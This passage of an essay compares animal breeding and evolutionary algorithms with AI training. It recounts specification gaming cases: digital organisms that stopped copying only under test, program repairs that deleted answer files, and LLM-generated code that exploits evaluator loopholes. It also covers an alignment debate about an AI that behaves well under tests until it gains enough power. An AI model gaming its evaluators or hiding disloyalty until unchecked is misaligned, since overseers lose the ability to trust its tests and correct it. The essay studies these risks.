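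Taller towers scored higher because a uniform tower that topples without sliding moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height. Over the ten-second test, a 10-metre tower would average half a metre per second and a 20-metre tower one metre per second, without using a joint. A longer test would have made falling less rewarding, because a tower falls only once. Over 100 seconds, the 10-metre tower would average just 0.05 metres per second, while a walker would keep up its speed.

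The trick was obvious from the animation but not from the scores. Sims changed the test to let each creature settle first, with friction and joint forces switched off, and measured its speed only after its centre of mass had stopped sinking. He then got creatures that crawled, hopped and walked.

A similar fix failed for another researcher, Peter Krcah, who wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched these creatures, he saw that each had a heavy head on a long pole and toppled head first, swinging its foot into the air. DeepMind's robot arm exploited almost the same measure when it earned its reward by flipping a Lego block.

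Sims's simulator also had errors. It calculated motion step by step, using a simple method that became inaccurate when parts moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated errors pushed them forward, and some jumpers launched themselves by knocking two of their own corners together. A real tower would fall as the simulated one did, but twitching would not push a real swimmer forward, so for someone who wanted to build robots, the twitching would be a mismatch between test and use. Sims wanted lifelike animation and never needed the creatures to work outside the simulator, so for him both tricks were specification gaming. He kept some of the failures, and his page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of "bloopers".

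### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. This kind of digital evolution has no fitness function, because the programs that copy fastest become common without anyone scoring them. Programs could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks.

Ofria wanted to study how the organisms evolve to withstand a high rate of harmful mutations. To isolate this effect, he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

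Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while those in the normal environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs, so the system measured no improvement and let them live.

This result could evolve without foresight. Most likely, a mutation first happened to halt copying on those particular inputs. This did the organism little harm, because the inputs seldom occurred outside the test. Any of its descendants that later became faster would also halt in the test and survive, while faster mutants in other lineages died. The halting response would then spread along with the speed.

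Ofria made the test inputs vary in the same way as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms now randomly performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could still benefit from the task about half the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

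The fixed inputs made the test differ from actual use, but organisms still got past the test after that mismatch was removed. This is specification gaming, because the deletion rule relied on one brief measurement that an organism could pass without being slow. It goes further than the case of the weeds that looked like rice, because Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test, while the weeds look the same whether or not a farmer is inspecting them.

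Ofria co-wrote the paper, so the account is first-hand, but it omits the copying rates and the number of populations that evolved the trick.

### Repairs that deleted the answers

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to their code. It scores each changed program by the number of tests it passes. In one set of experiments, the tests compared the program's output with correct output stored in text files, and smaller differences received higher scores. The researchers wanted a program that produced the correct output.

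After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files containing the correct output, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing.

In Lehman and colleagues' version, the deletion gave perfect scores to every program, including the one responsible. If so, the deletion was an accident that selection did not favour, because the selection differential is zero when every program gets the same score. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, describes the incident slightly differently in his talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In his version, GenProg's repair was to delete the trusted file and output nothing, which suggests that an empty output matched a missing file. A program that did both could then have outscored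 others that still printed something, and selection would have favoured it.

Neither account describes the exact fix. Lehman and colleagues report only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced working programs in every GenProg case they describe. The obvious precautions are to store the correct output where the tested program cannot change it and to count a missing file as a failure.

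Weimer gives several simpler examples. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order. In another case, GenProg had to repair a web server with a security hole that attackers could reach through the server's function for receiving data. The researchers supplied five tests of normal behaviour, none of which used that function, and GenProg deleted the function. After they added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

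In both cases the researchers had tested for one property and assumed the rest. A human programmer would not think of fixing a sorting program by making it return nothing, so nobody had written a test to catch that. Weimer advises anyone writing tests for such a system to check whether they could be passed by a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes.

GenProg also made many genuine repairs. Its creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), write in their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that it mattered mainly because it showed that a computer could generate useful repairs for non-trivial bugs at all.

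### A circuit that became a radio

Researchers have also evolved physical electronic circuits by having a computer rewire real components and measure how each circuit behaves. This avoids simulator bugs because the physics isn't simulated, but the circuit can then respond to conditions in the room.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and a set of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. In early trials Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and strength of a real oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so selection had nothing to start from. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and gave more credit for a steady frequency close to the target.

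Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were apparently picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board, which Layzell had not intended to be part of the circuit, acted as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only about two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score.

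For an engineer who wanted an oscillator, this is specification gaming, and the credit for noise helped to cause it. Without that credit, however, Layzell might not have got any oscillators either. Bird and Layzell present the radio as a different kind of success, because the circuit had acquired a sensor that nobody designed. They argue that this could hardly happen in a simulation, where the programmer must decide in advance which influences exist.

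Some of the successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings. One kind stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30%.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a better-known circuit. Thompson evolved it on a corner of a reconfigurable chip to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, without a clock. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each, the best circuit did this perfectly with 32 of the 100 available cells. A few of these cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They probably affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

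Lehman and colleagues write that this circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited the peculiarities of one chip. But in Thompson's own results, the circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range it had been exposed to during evolution and began to make brief errors outside it. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson gave no results for a second chip.

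Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, so the only problem was that the test conditions differed from the conditions of use. He planned to test each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, much as egg companies test hens from one family on several farms.

### Stories chosen because they were surprising

Lehman and colleagues collected their anecdotes by sending a request to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. From 90 submissions, they selected 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and they made the contributors co-authors. The stories are therefore mostly first-hand, which makes them better evidence than the third-hand accounts of Muir's hens. But nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the same 32 stories could have come from 1,000 projects or 100,000, and we can't tell from them how common such results are.

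The collection shows that these failures can happen in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often they happen, because anecdotes overrepresent failures. Lehman and colleagues still conclude from the number and variety of stories that surprise is common, and they suggest surveying researchers to measure how common it is. Published papers don't show the frequency either. They underrepresent failures because they usually describe the final version of an experiment and leave out the failed attempts that led to it.

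Many of the 32 surprises were not failures. In one experiment, researchers searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but one simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Fixing such flaws did not always work. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which their energy formula allowed. The physicists corrected the formula, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

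### From breeding stories to lists for AI researchers

Researchers had been sharing such stories informally for years. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna combined several collections into a master list, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She counted evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function and reinforcement learning programs that game a reward as the same type of failure. The list shows what to look out for, but because it excludes solutions that are merely poor, it cannot be used to estimate how common gaming is in real projects.

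Lehman and colleagues write that evolving designs with a fitness function relies on the same principles as animal breeding, and they see the same problem in the directed evolution of enzymes. They also offer their examples to AI safety researchers as evidence that it is hard to foresee what a reward will encourage. Evolutionary algorithms fall between animal breeding and reinforcement learning, because they breed a population, as a farmer does, but score its members with a formula that a programmer wrote.

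### When a language model proposes the mutations

In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, Yudkowsky described evolutionary algorithms as weak. He wrote that they sometimes matched human designers on problems with a few dozen parts or criteria, but rarely did better than simpler methods such as beam search, which extends only the few best candidates at each step. He added, "And for this weakness, let us all be thankful." An evolutionary biologist commented that the essay overstated how slow evolution is, since strong selection can quickly produce simple multicellular organisms in a laboratory.

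Random mutation is one reason for the weakness, because most random changes to a working program damage it. Lehman and colleagues report that early evolved programs filled up with useless code as a result. Nobody had selected for this code, and it did not raise a program's own score. But mutations in it were harmless, so programs with more of it had offspring that more often kept their parents' score. The programs grew until they took too long to test, and they improved more slowly because fewer mutations had any effect.

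Researchers now often have a language model write the changes instead. Typically the model receives some of the best programs so far and their scores, then writes a new one. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported mathematical discoveries made this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025, and other developers soon released an open-source version, OpenEvolve.

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let language model agents run experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. On two tasks in designing problem-solving procedures, their system produced better programs than both OpenEvolve and the same system without experiments. It matched their final quality with far fewer scored attempts, at a similar cost. On 12 problems in finding the equation behind a set of data, it recovered the correct form more often than earlier language model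 systems and conventional evolved programs.

It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. A language model might find equally good programs by making many independent attempts. One paper cited in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) is titled *Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution*, which echoes Yudkowsky's comparison with beam search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for judging methods by the amount of text the model processes. Counting only scored attempts would favour a method like Peng and colleagues', whose agents do much of their work between scores, although in their case the overall cost was similar.

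*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to improve the performance of computer systems, warns that programs generated by language models also exploit loopholes in the evaluator, the code that scores them. This happened much more often, and in subtler ways, when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. The comparison varied only how much the model could change, so it does not show that a more capable model would exploit the evaluator more.

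The paper recommends limiting the model to small edits where possible, so that it cannot alter the parts of the program that keep the results correct. If the model has to rewrite whole files, the paper recommends first removing any code that does not need to evolve. Small edits leave the evaluator fewer errors to catch, but presumably rule out some real improvements that require rewriting the program.

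## Foxes bred for tameness, and what breeding suggests about AI

Some breeding programmes produce the trait people wanted without doing much harm. In Siberia, researchers who selected foxes for tameness got foxes that wag their tails at people. Some writers on AI think breeding successes suggest that training AI could work too, while others cite tigers and flat-faced dogs as counterexamples.

### Selecting foxes by how they react to a hand

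Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, wanted to know why so many domestic animals have floppy ears, curled tails and white patches that their wild relatives lack. He suspected that these traits had a single cause: genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry affect both an animal's temperament and its growth as an embryo, so people who bred the tamest animals could have changed their looks without trying to. To test this, he planned to select for tameness alone and see what else appeared.

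According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, Belyaev disguised the work as an effort to improve fur farming. In a pilot study, his team tested about 100 silver foxes (red foxes with dark fur) each year and bred from a dozen or so slightly calmer ones. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) dates the experiment itself from 1959, when Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut worked on it with him and led it after he died in 1985.

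The researchers did not train the foxes, because they wanted any tameness to come from their genes. Most of the foxes lived in cages and met people only briefly. An experimenter tested each pup every month from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. The experimenter did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where the pup could go to another pup instead.

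The researchers then assigned each fox to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled. Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that, like dogs, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
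|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30–35 | 70–80% |

The figure for the sixth generation comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the others come from Trut's 1999 article.

In the years before Trut wrote, only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females became parents, an average selection intensity of about 1.75. The team also crossed calm and fearful foxes, swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes react to an experimenter. The breeder's equation therefore predicts that tameness will rise by 0.35 × 1.75 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the elite class should have grown from 2% in the sixth generation to about 65% by the tenth.

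The actual share was 18%, so the experiment, though famous for its speed, progressed much more slowly than the equation predicts. Weaker selection in the early years probably doesn't explain the gap, since *Human Social Evolution* reports that the team bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation, which gives the same intensity. The 35% may include gene effects that parents do not reliably pass on. To prevent inbreeding, the researchers also brought in foxes from commercial farms, which would have diluted their gains.

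The tame foxes' bodies changed in ways closely related to their behaviour. Ordinary farm foxes begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the selected foxes begin at nine weeks or later, which gives them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' blood levels of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, were slightly more than half those of a control group. After about 30 generations, the levels had halved again.

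The tameness also carried over to situations outside the selection tests. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all came back. Trut and others raised a few pups as pets and found them good-tempered, "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". But friendliness towards people did not make the foxes gentle with each other. When several pups met a handler in an enclosure, they competed for attention and snarled fiercely at one another. Selection had a similar limit in the hens that Muir selected for living peacefully in family cages. Males of that line were more aggressive than unselected males in staged contests.

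### Spotted coats and Canadian ancestors

Unusual coats appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, mostly with patches of white, and then floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations the team also saw foxes with shorter legs and tails, and with underbites or overbites. Popular accounts can give the impression that most of the tame foxes look like this. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, list how common several of the traits were:

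| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears, perhaps the best-known result, were almost equally rare in both populations, and some later stood up. The curled tails may be due mostly to behavior rather than anatomy. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a fox that is pleased to see people may hold its tail up more often.

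Most of these extra traits were harmless, though a misaligned jaw is a defect. Fox farmers in Canada had noticed that crossing two white-marked foxes sometimes produced animals that held their heads askew, and Belyaev later described the same trait in his own foxes. Some of the selected vixens mated outside the normal season, but none of the resulting pups survived to adulthood. A breeder who wanted only tame foxes would consider all of these side effects, but the extra traits were hardly unintended in Belyaev's experiment, because they were its purpose.

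Lord and colleagues doubt that selection for tameness caused traits such as white markings and floppy ears. The founding foxes came from a population that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had begun breeding in the 1880s, so they were not wild, although the title of the Scientific American article suggests they were. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur industry promoter, supplied 65 pairs from the island to start fox farming in the Soviet Union. A 1922 photograph shows Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms. The island's farmers deliberately bred for white markings, and adult foxes there occasionally had floppy ears.

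Lord and colleagues propose three conditions for attributing a trait to selection for tameness. The trait must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection begins. It must be more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. Within the selected population, tamer animals must be more likely to have it. They looked at foxes and seven other mammals and found no species in which the evidence met all three conditions.

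Missing data explain part of this result. Lord and colleagues found no published figures on whether the tamest foxes are also the most spotted, so the traits went untested on the last condition rather than failing it. Their argument about chance is stronger. The foxes went through three bottlenecks, when a few animals founded the Canadian farms, the Soviet farms and then Belyaev's population. Genetic drift alone can make a gene for white patches 12 times as common in one small population as in another. Nobody can rule out drift with a single tame line, but breeding several lines separately for tameness would show whether white patches became common each time.

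Trut had considered a similar objection in 1999, that strong selection on any trait might disrupt development and produce oddities. She answered that foxes, dogs, pigs and cattle should then have acquired different oddities, but domestic animals look strikingly alike. Her answer depends on that likeness, which Lord and colleagues also dispute. Many of the supposedly shared traits occur mainly in modern breeds, whose breeders often selected for looks.

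### Replies and later genetic work

*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) accepts some of the criticism about the foxes' origins but calls the three conditions too strict, because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. In *Straw Foxes* (2020), Zeder also rejects the evaluation. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that even the evidence for these shared features rests on poor comparisons. To show that domestication shrinks the brain, for instance, researchers had compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from a different species, the vicuña. They accept only tameness as common to all domestic animals, and point out that people don't call an animal domesticated unless it is tame.

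Later work has confirmed the Canadian origin. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024) examined maternally inherited DNA from 369 foxes in ten farm populations. All 15 variants they found are native to North America, and most fit an eastern Canadian ancestry. Trut co-wrote the paper, so this part of the dispute is over.

The Siberian researchers have also bred a line of foxes for aggression towards people since the late 1960s. A comparison of tame, aggressive and unselected foxes found 103 regions of the genome that selection may have altered. According to *Fear and Foxes*, the tame foxes have less ACTH, a hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to release corticosteroids.

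One of those regions contains the gene SorCS1, which affects connections between nerve cells. The University of Illinois describes a test in which a handler stands by the cage, opens the door, reaches in and then closes it, spending a minute on each step. The tamest foxes, which keep asking for attention after the door has closed, have a version of SorCS1 that does not occur in the aggressive line. But the region around the gene explains less than 3% of the variation in this behaviour among crossbred foxes. Anna Kukekova, who led the genetic work, warns against making too much of the finding, because tameness does not depend on a single gene.

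Crossing two selected lines and then interbreeding the hybrids is a good way to separate a real genetic link from drift, because it shuffles the genes and should separate traits that became common in the same line by chance. Guerrero-Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, did this with the wild ancestor of the chicken after eight generations of selection for high or low fear of humans. They report that the selection involved parts of the genome already associated with the different brains of domestic chickens. This suggests that selecting for tameness can change more than behaviour, at least in that species. In an experiment with rats selected for tameness, however, white spots and tameness were not inherited together.

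The experiment therefore succeeded at what a breeder would care about, but the evidence for Belyaev's larger theory is weak. The selection criterion measured friendliness towards a person fairly directly, and the foxes became friendly. This is less surprising because some of the founders were already calm. Belyaev's team had less success with wild river otters and gave up after few of them bred in captivity.

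### Christiano's breeding argument

Yudkowsky has long compared AI training to natural selection. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving descendants, yet people use contraception. He argues that training an AI on a goal likewise need not produce an AI that wants the goal. He and Nate Soares repeat the comparison in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

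Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that natural selection is a weak comparison for AI training because people can shape training on purpose. He thought animal breeding was a better one, and imagined a programme that bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. The people it produced would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

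Another participant in the discussion added a reason to expect this. Breeders can't see evolutionary fitness in an animal and select for it directly, as they can with docility or size. People also tend to value the traits they have. Altruistic people often want to become more altruistic, so people bred for friendliness might try to become friendlier.

Christiano claims only that the process would work for a long time, and that the comparison supports "a much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's. The foxes support the part of his claim about the present range of behaviour. Researchers scored foxes for friendliness and selected for it for more than 50 generations. The foxes became friendlier without being trained, and those that moved into people's homes stayed friendly.

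The fox experiment has no bearing on the part about greater ability, because nobody bred the foxes to be cleverer. Lord and colleagues report that the selected foxes' brains did not change in size. At every stage the selectors understood far more than the animals did. A fox could not know that its response to a hand decided whether it would breed, but a person in Christiano's programme could know what they were being selected for and might act friendly for that reason.

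The breeders in that programme would also come from the population they were breeding. If an early generation of them mistook agreeableness for friendliness, the next would be unusually agreeable and might be less likely to notice the mistake. The Siberian experiment did not have this risk because humans chose which foxes would breed.

The list of domestic animals is also a biased sample, because it leaves out failed attempts at domestication, such as the otters that would not breed in captivity. A person who judges breeding by dogs, horses and tame foxes will therefore overestimate how often it produces friendly animals.

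### Tigers and pugs

In the comments on the 2025 announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a critic quoted Christiano's argument and asked why the book's chapter did not answer it. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the book, replied in a personal capacity and began with the colour of tigers. Orange fur stands out against green leaves to humans, but deer and antelope can hardly tell the two colours apart, so it hides the tiger well enough from them. The staff member concluded that selection "squirted sideways" in an unchecked direction.

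On this view, developers select AI systems by their behaviour in tests, and any trait the tests do not detect is free to vary. Breeders have an advantage over AI developers because dogs and humans vary in familiar ways and can change only so much in a few generations, whereas nobody understands large language models that well. The staff member later added that even breeders with an animal they knew well and a clear target could not produce pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems.

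The tiger is a good example of a test with a blind spot, but a weaker example of free variation, because mammals do not make green pigment and orange was among the few colours available to it. The values an unchecked trait can take depend on what the animal already has and on which other traits share genes with it.

In the foxes, the unmonitored traits mostly changed little. After more than 20 generations of intense selection on behaviour, nearly nine in ten foxes still had no white patches, and the team recorded no change that would have alarmed a fur farmer. Chickens selected for growth fared much worse. In breeding, then, unmonitored traits can stay nearly constant or deteriorate badly, depending on how they are connected to the selected trait. The staff member would reply that AI systems have many more traits that nobody knows to look for, and no breeding experiment can test that.

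Pugs fit the argument less well than tigers do. Anyone can hear a pug struggling to breathe, so breeders could always notice the problem. It persisted because buyers wanted flat faces. The lesson for AI, if there is one, is that people may go on rewarding a trait after they know it does harm.

The critic also objected to a drawing the staff member had used to illustrate the argument, in which a few lines stood for the tests and many strange shapes fitted between them as well as the intended shape did. The critic said that neural networks do not find all these shapes equally easily. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and simple patterns correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so training tends to find roughly the simplest pattern that fits the examples. The critic added that developers can supply billions of examples, and that nobody could breed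 a dog to speak English as language models do.

The critic called the situation terrifying and was not arguing that AI is safe. If networks favour simple solutions, the problem is that nobody knows which examples would make the desired behaviour the simplest one that fits. The staff member agreed that networks prefer simplicity and saw this as a reason for slight hope, but thought the preference too weak to solve the problem. The staff member also said that anyone who claims to have tested for everything that matters has to prove it. The critic then partly conceded that the preference is too weak, but insisted that the argument has to be about how networks generalize.

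Selection works fastest on variation that is already common in the population, so breeding tends toward simple solutions, which are not always the ones the breeder had in mind. Tryon's bright rats may have made fewer errors partly because they were less afraid of the machinery. Likewise, a fox could let a person touch it for several reasons. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* lists the meanings researchers have given to tameness, including less fear, less aggression, a weaker response to stress in general, more sociability, and even duller hearing and eyesight.

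A fox could have passed a test of whether it bites merely because it lacked fear or barely noticed the hand. Belyaev and Trut also separated the foxes that tolerated handling from those that sought it, and they added another class when the best foxes began to exceed the top of the scale. This supports Christiano, who imagined careful breeders improving their selection as they went. It also supports the staff member, because the method worked only on the differences that the researchers had thought to score.

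### Dogs as a model for AI training

A later forum essay goes further than Christiano and argues that selective breeding is a better analogy than natural selection for gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Breeders choose the environment where they test their animals, just as AI developers choose the text and tasks used in training. According to the essay, dogs adapted to the environments that people actually put them in, so it is misleading to say that they evolved to maximize their descendants in every possible environment.

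The essay presents the results as fairly reassuring. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release the bonding hormone oxytocin when they see a human face. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation, and most of those that do are from lines bred for aggression. The essay predicts that gradient descent will do better still, partly because a language model can represent an idea such as human welfare, which breeding could hardly put into a dog's genes. It also acknowledges that a model that understands what its developers want may not act on it.

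The essay also warns that a superintelligent dog might still love having an owner but decide that humans were not very good owners. It might build replacements that played with it more and loved it better, and get rid of humanity in the process. The essay responds that breeders raising dogs to superintelligence would have plenty of time to improve the dogs' goals along the way, and that AI developers could likewise train for good values and ability together.

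People have selected dogs for pleasant or useful behaviour while humans control the food, the doors and the breeding. Under those conditions, a dog that wants its owner to be well would behave much the same as a dog that wants to be near somebody who feeds it. Breeders have no need to distinguish between them, so there is little reason to think that selection has favoured one over the other.

The history of dogs is also less like deliberate training than the essay suggests. Wolves may have begun living near people without anyone choosing them, and Trut describes a long debate about how intentional domestication was. Lord and colleagues note that some of the clearest genetic signs of selection in dogs involve digesting starch, presumably because dogs lived on human food. Intensive breeding to a standard is mostly recent. Dogs are therefore good evidence that a species can live peacefully with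 people after thousands of years of mixed selection pressures, but weaker evidence about what an AI developer can achieve by choosing a criterion.

The essay ends by playing down all such comparisons, since none can replace experiments on gradient descent itself. It mentions that training on a narrow task can sometimes shift a language model's whole personality in a way that people's experiences rarely do, an effect no one would have predicted from dogs or foxes.

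### A test that cannot cover a gain in power

One commenter objects that the breeding analogy leaves out what happens once an AI becomes very powerful. It would then have many more options than an animal has during breeding and could change the world around it far more, and nobody can safely test how it would behave in that position. Testers could hand over power gradually, but a disloyal AI could behave well until it had enough, like a disloyal general given one battalion at a time. Testers could also stage a scenario in which the AI appears to have taken over, but just as a person wouldn't believe he had become emperor of the galaxy, the AI probably wouldn't believe the scenario was real.

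Breeders would treat this problem as a question about two traits, friendliness under supervision and friendliness with great power, and ask how strong the genetic correlation between them is. Egg companies can estimate such a correlation by housing some sister hens in single cages and others in group cages. Nobody has records of how friendly an AI is when it has power over humanity, and collecting them could be fatal.

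In several breeding cases, a good result carried over badly to new conditions. Commercial hens that laid well when housed alone killed one another in groups, and pigs bred among peaceful relatives were attacked when farmers mixed them with ordinary pigs. In both cases people discovered the problem by using the animals and could then change the breeding programme. The foxes that escaped and came home are a mildly encouraging counterexample. But escaping gave them no power over anybody, and Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild, so returning was also in their own interest.

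Christiano's programme reduces the problem by testing continually. Suppose friendliness at one level of ability correlates at 0.95 with friendliness at the next, and these correlations multiply across levels. A single test would then correlate at only about 0.6 with behaviour ten levels higher. If the breeders tested again at every level, each test would only have to predict behaviour at the next level, where the correlation is still 0.95.

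The calculation assumes that the levels are close together and that the subjects are not waiting for a better moment. The disloyal general is waiting, so he passes every test until the last. A fox could not do this, because it would have to understand what the experimenters were selecting for and how its position might change later. The fox experiment is therefore not evidence for or against the general's strategy. Even if the objection is right, gradual tests are still useful. They would catch the subjects that become unfriendly as soon as they can get away with a little, which would give some warning that others may be waiting.

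### AI as a domesticated species

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, starts from a 2019 argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argued that humans want power and dominance because natural selection rewarded those drives, while AI systems have no reason to acquire them because they are built by people. Others have called this false reassurance, partly because AI systems may also compete and evolve as people copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

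According to the paper, AI systems do undergo a kind of selection, but it resembles domestication. People decide which systems survive and can favour docile and obedient ones, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. The paper agrees, however, that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

The two lines of foxes are good evidence that the selector's wishes matter. Both descend from the same farm population, but one became affectionate and the other vicious. Human choice produced the aggressive foxes as much as the tame ones, so selection by people does not guarantee docility. The result depends on what people select for, and customers may pay for an AI system that wins negotiations or captures their attention.

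Muir's commercial hens were also domesticated and docile enough for farm workers to handle, but they killed each other. If companies selected AI systems for obedience to their own users, the systems could still be ruthless towards everyone else, much as the tame fox pups licked the handler's hand and snarled at their littermates.

Przewalski's horse, which lives on the Asian steppe, provides some evidence about going feral too. Lord, Larson and Karlsson cite genetic work showing that it descends from the first horses people domesticated. Its ancestors escaped human control, and their descendants lived so independently that zoologists long took them for the last truly wild horses.

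## How closely the cases match specification gaming in machine learning

Belyaev's team selected foxes for friendliness towards people and got friendly foxes. Most other cases went wrong in some way, but few of the farm cases are specification gaming. In the table below, an asterisk marks a goal that a breeder could have had but the experimenters probably did not. "None" means that the selection criterion matched the goal.

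| Case | Selection criterion | Intended goal | What appeared | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hens | Eggs laid alone in a cage | Hens that lay well in shared cages | 89% died in shared cages with untrimmed beaks | Mismatch |
| Hens scored while competing | Each hen's own eggs | More eggs | More eggs, more social dominance | Side effect, perhaps slight gaming |
| Pigs housed with relatives | Results among peaceful relatives | Pigs that thrive on ordinary farms | Pigs that took a beating from strangers | Mismatch |
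| Meat chickens | Weight at a set age | Cheap meat | Lame birds, hungry parents | Side effect |
| Dairy cows | Milk yield | More milk | Lower fertility | Side effect |
| Pugs and bulldogs | A short muzzle | A flat face | Breathing trouble | Side effect |
| Barnyard grass | Looking like rice to a weeder | A field without weeds | Weeds shaped like rice | Gaming |
| Quail in mixed cages | Each bird's own growth | A heavier flock | Little or no gain, birds that held back their cage mates | Gaming |
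| Beetles in small groups | Few adults on day 37 | To learn whether group size responds to selection | Small groups, more cannibalism | None |
| Beetles on scarce food | Survival on little flour | Frugal beetles* | Fast growers that ate slower ones | Gaming |
| "Bright" rats | Few wrong turns in one maze | To learn whether maze errors are heritable | Hungrier rats, less afraid of the apparatus | None (gaming if the goal is cleverer rats) |
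| Chickens with a weak stress response | Little stress hormone after meeting strangers | General resistance to stress* | An ordinary response to another stressor | Mismatch |
| "Nonemotional" rats | Few signs of fear in a bright enclosure | Docile rats* | Rats that attacked more often | Side effect |
| Foxes | Friendliness towards an experimenter | Tame foxes | Tame foxes, somewhat more white patches | Minor side effects |
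| Spiegelman's RNA | Speed of copying | Short RNA that copies fast | RNA that could no longer infect | None |
| P450 enzymes | Use of the helper molecule NADPH | More product | An enzyme that wasted NADPH | Gaming |
| Phage peptides | Staying in the dish after washing | Peptides that bind the target | Plastic binders and fast growers | Gaming |
| Sims's creatures | Average speed over ten seconds | Walking or crawling | Towers that fell over | Gaming |
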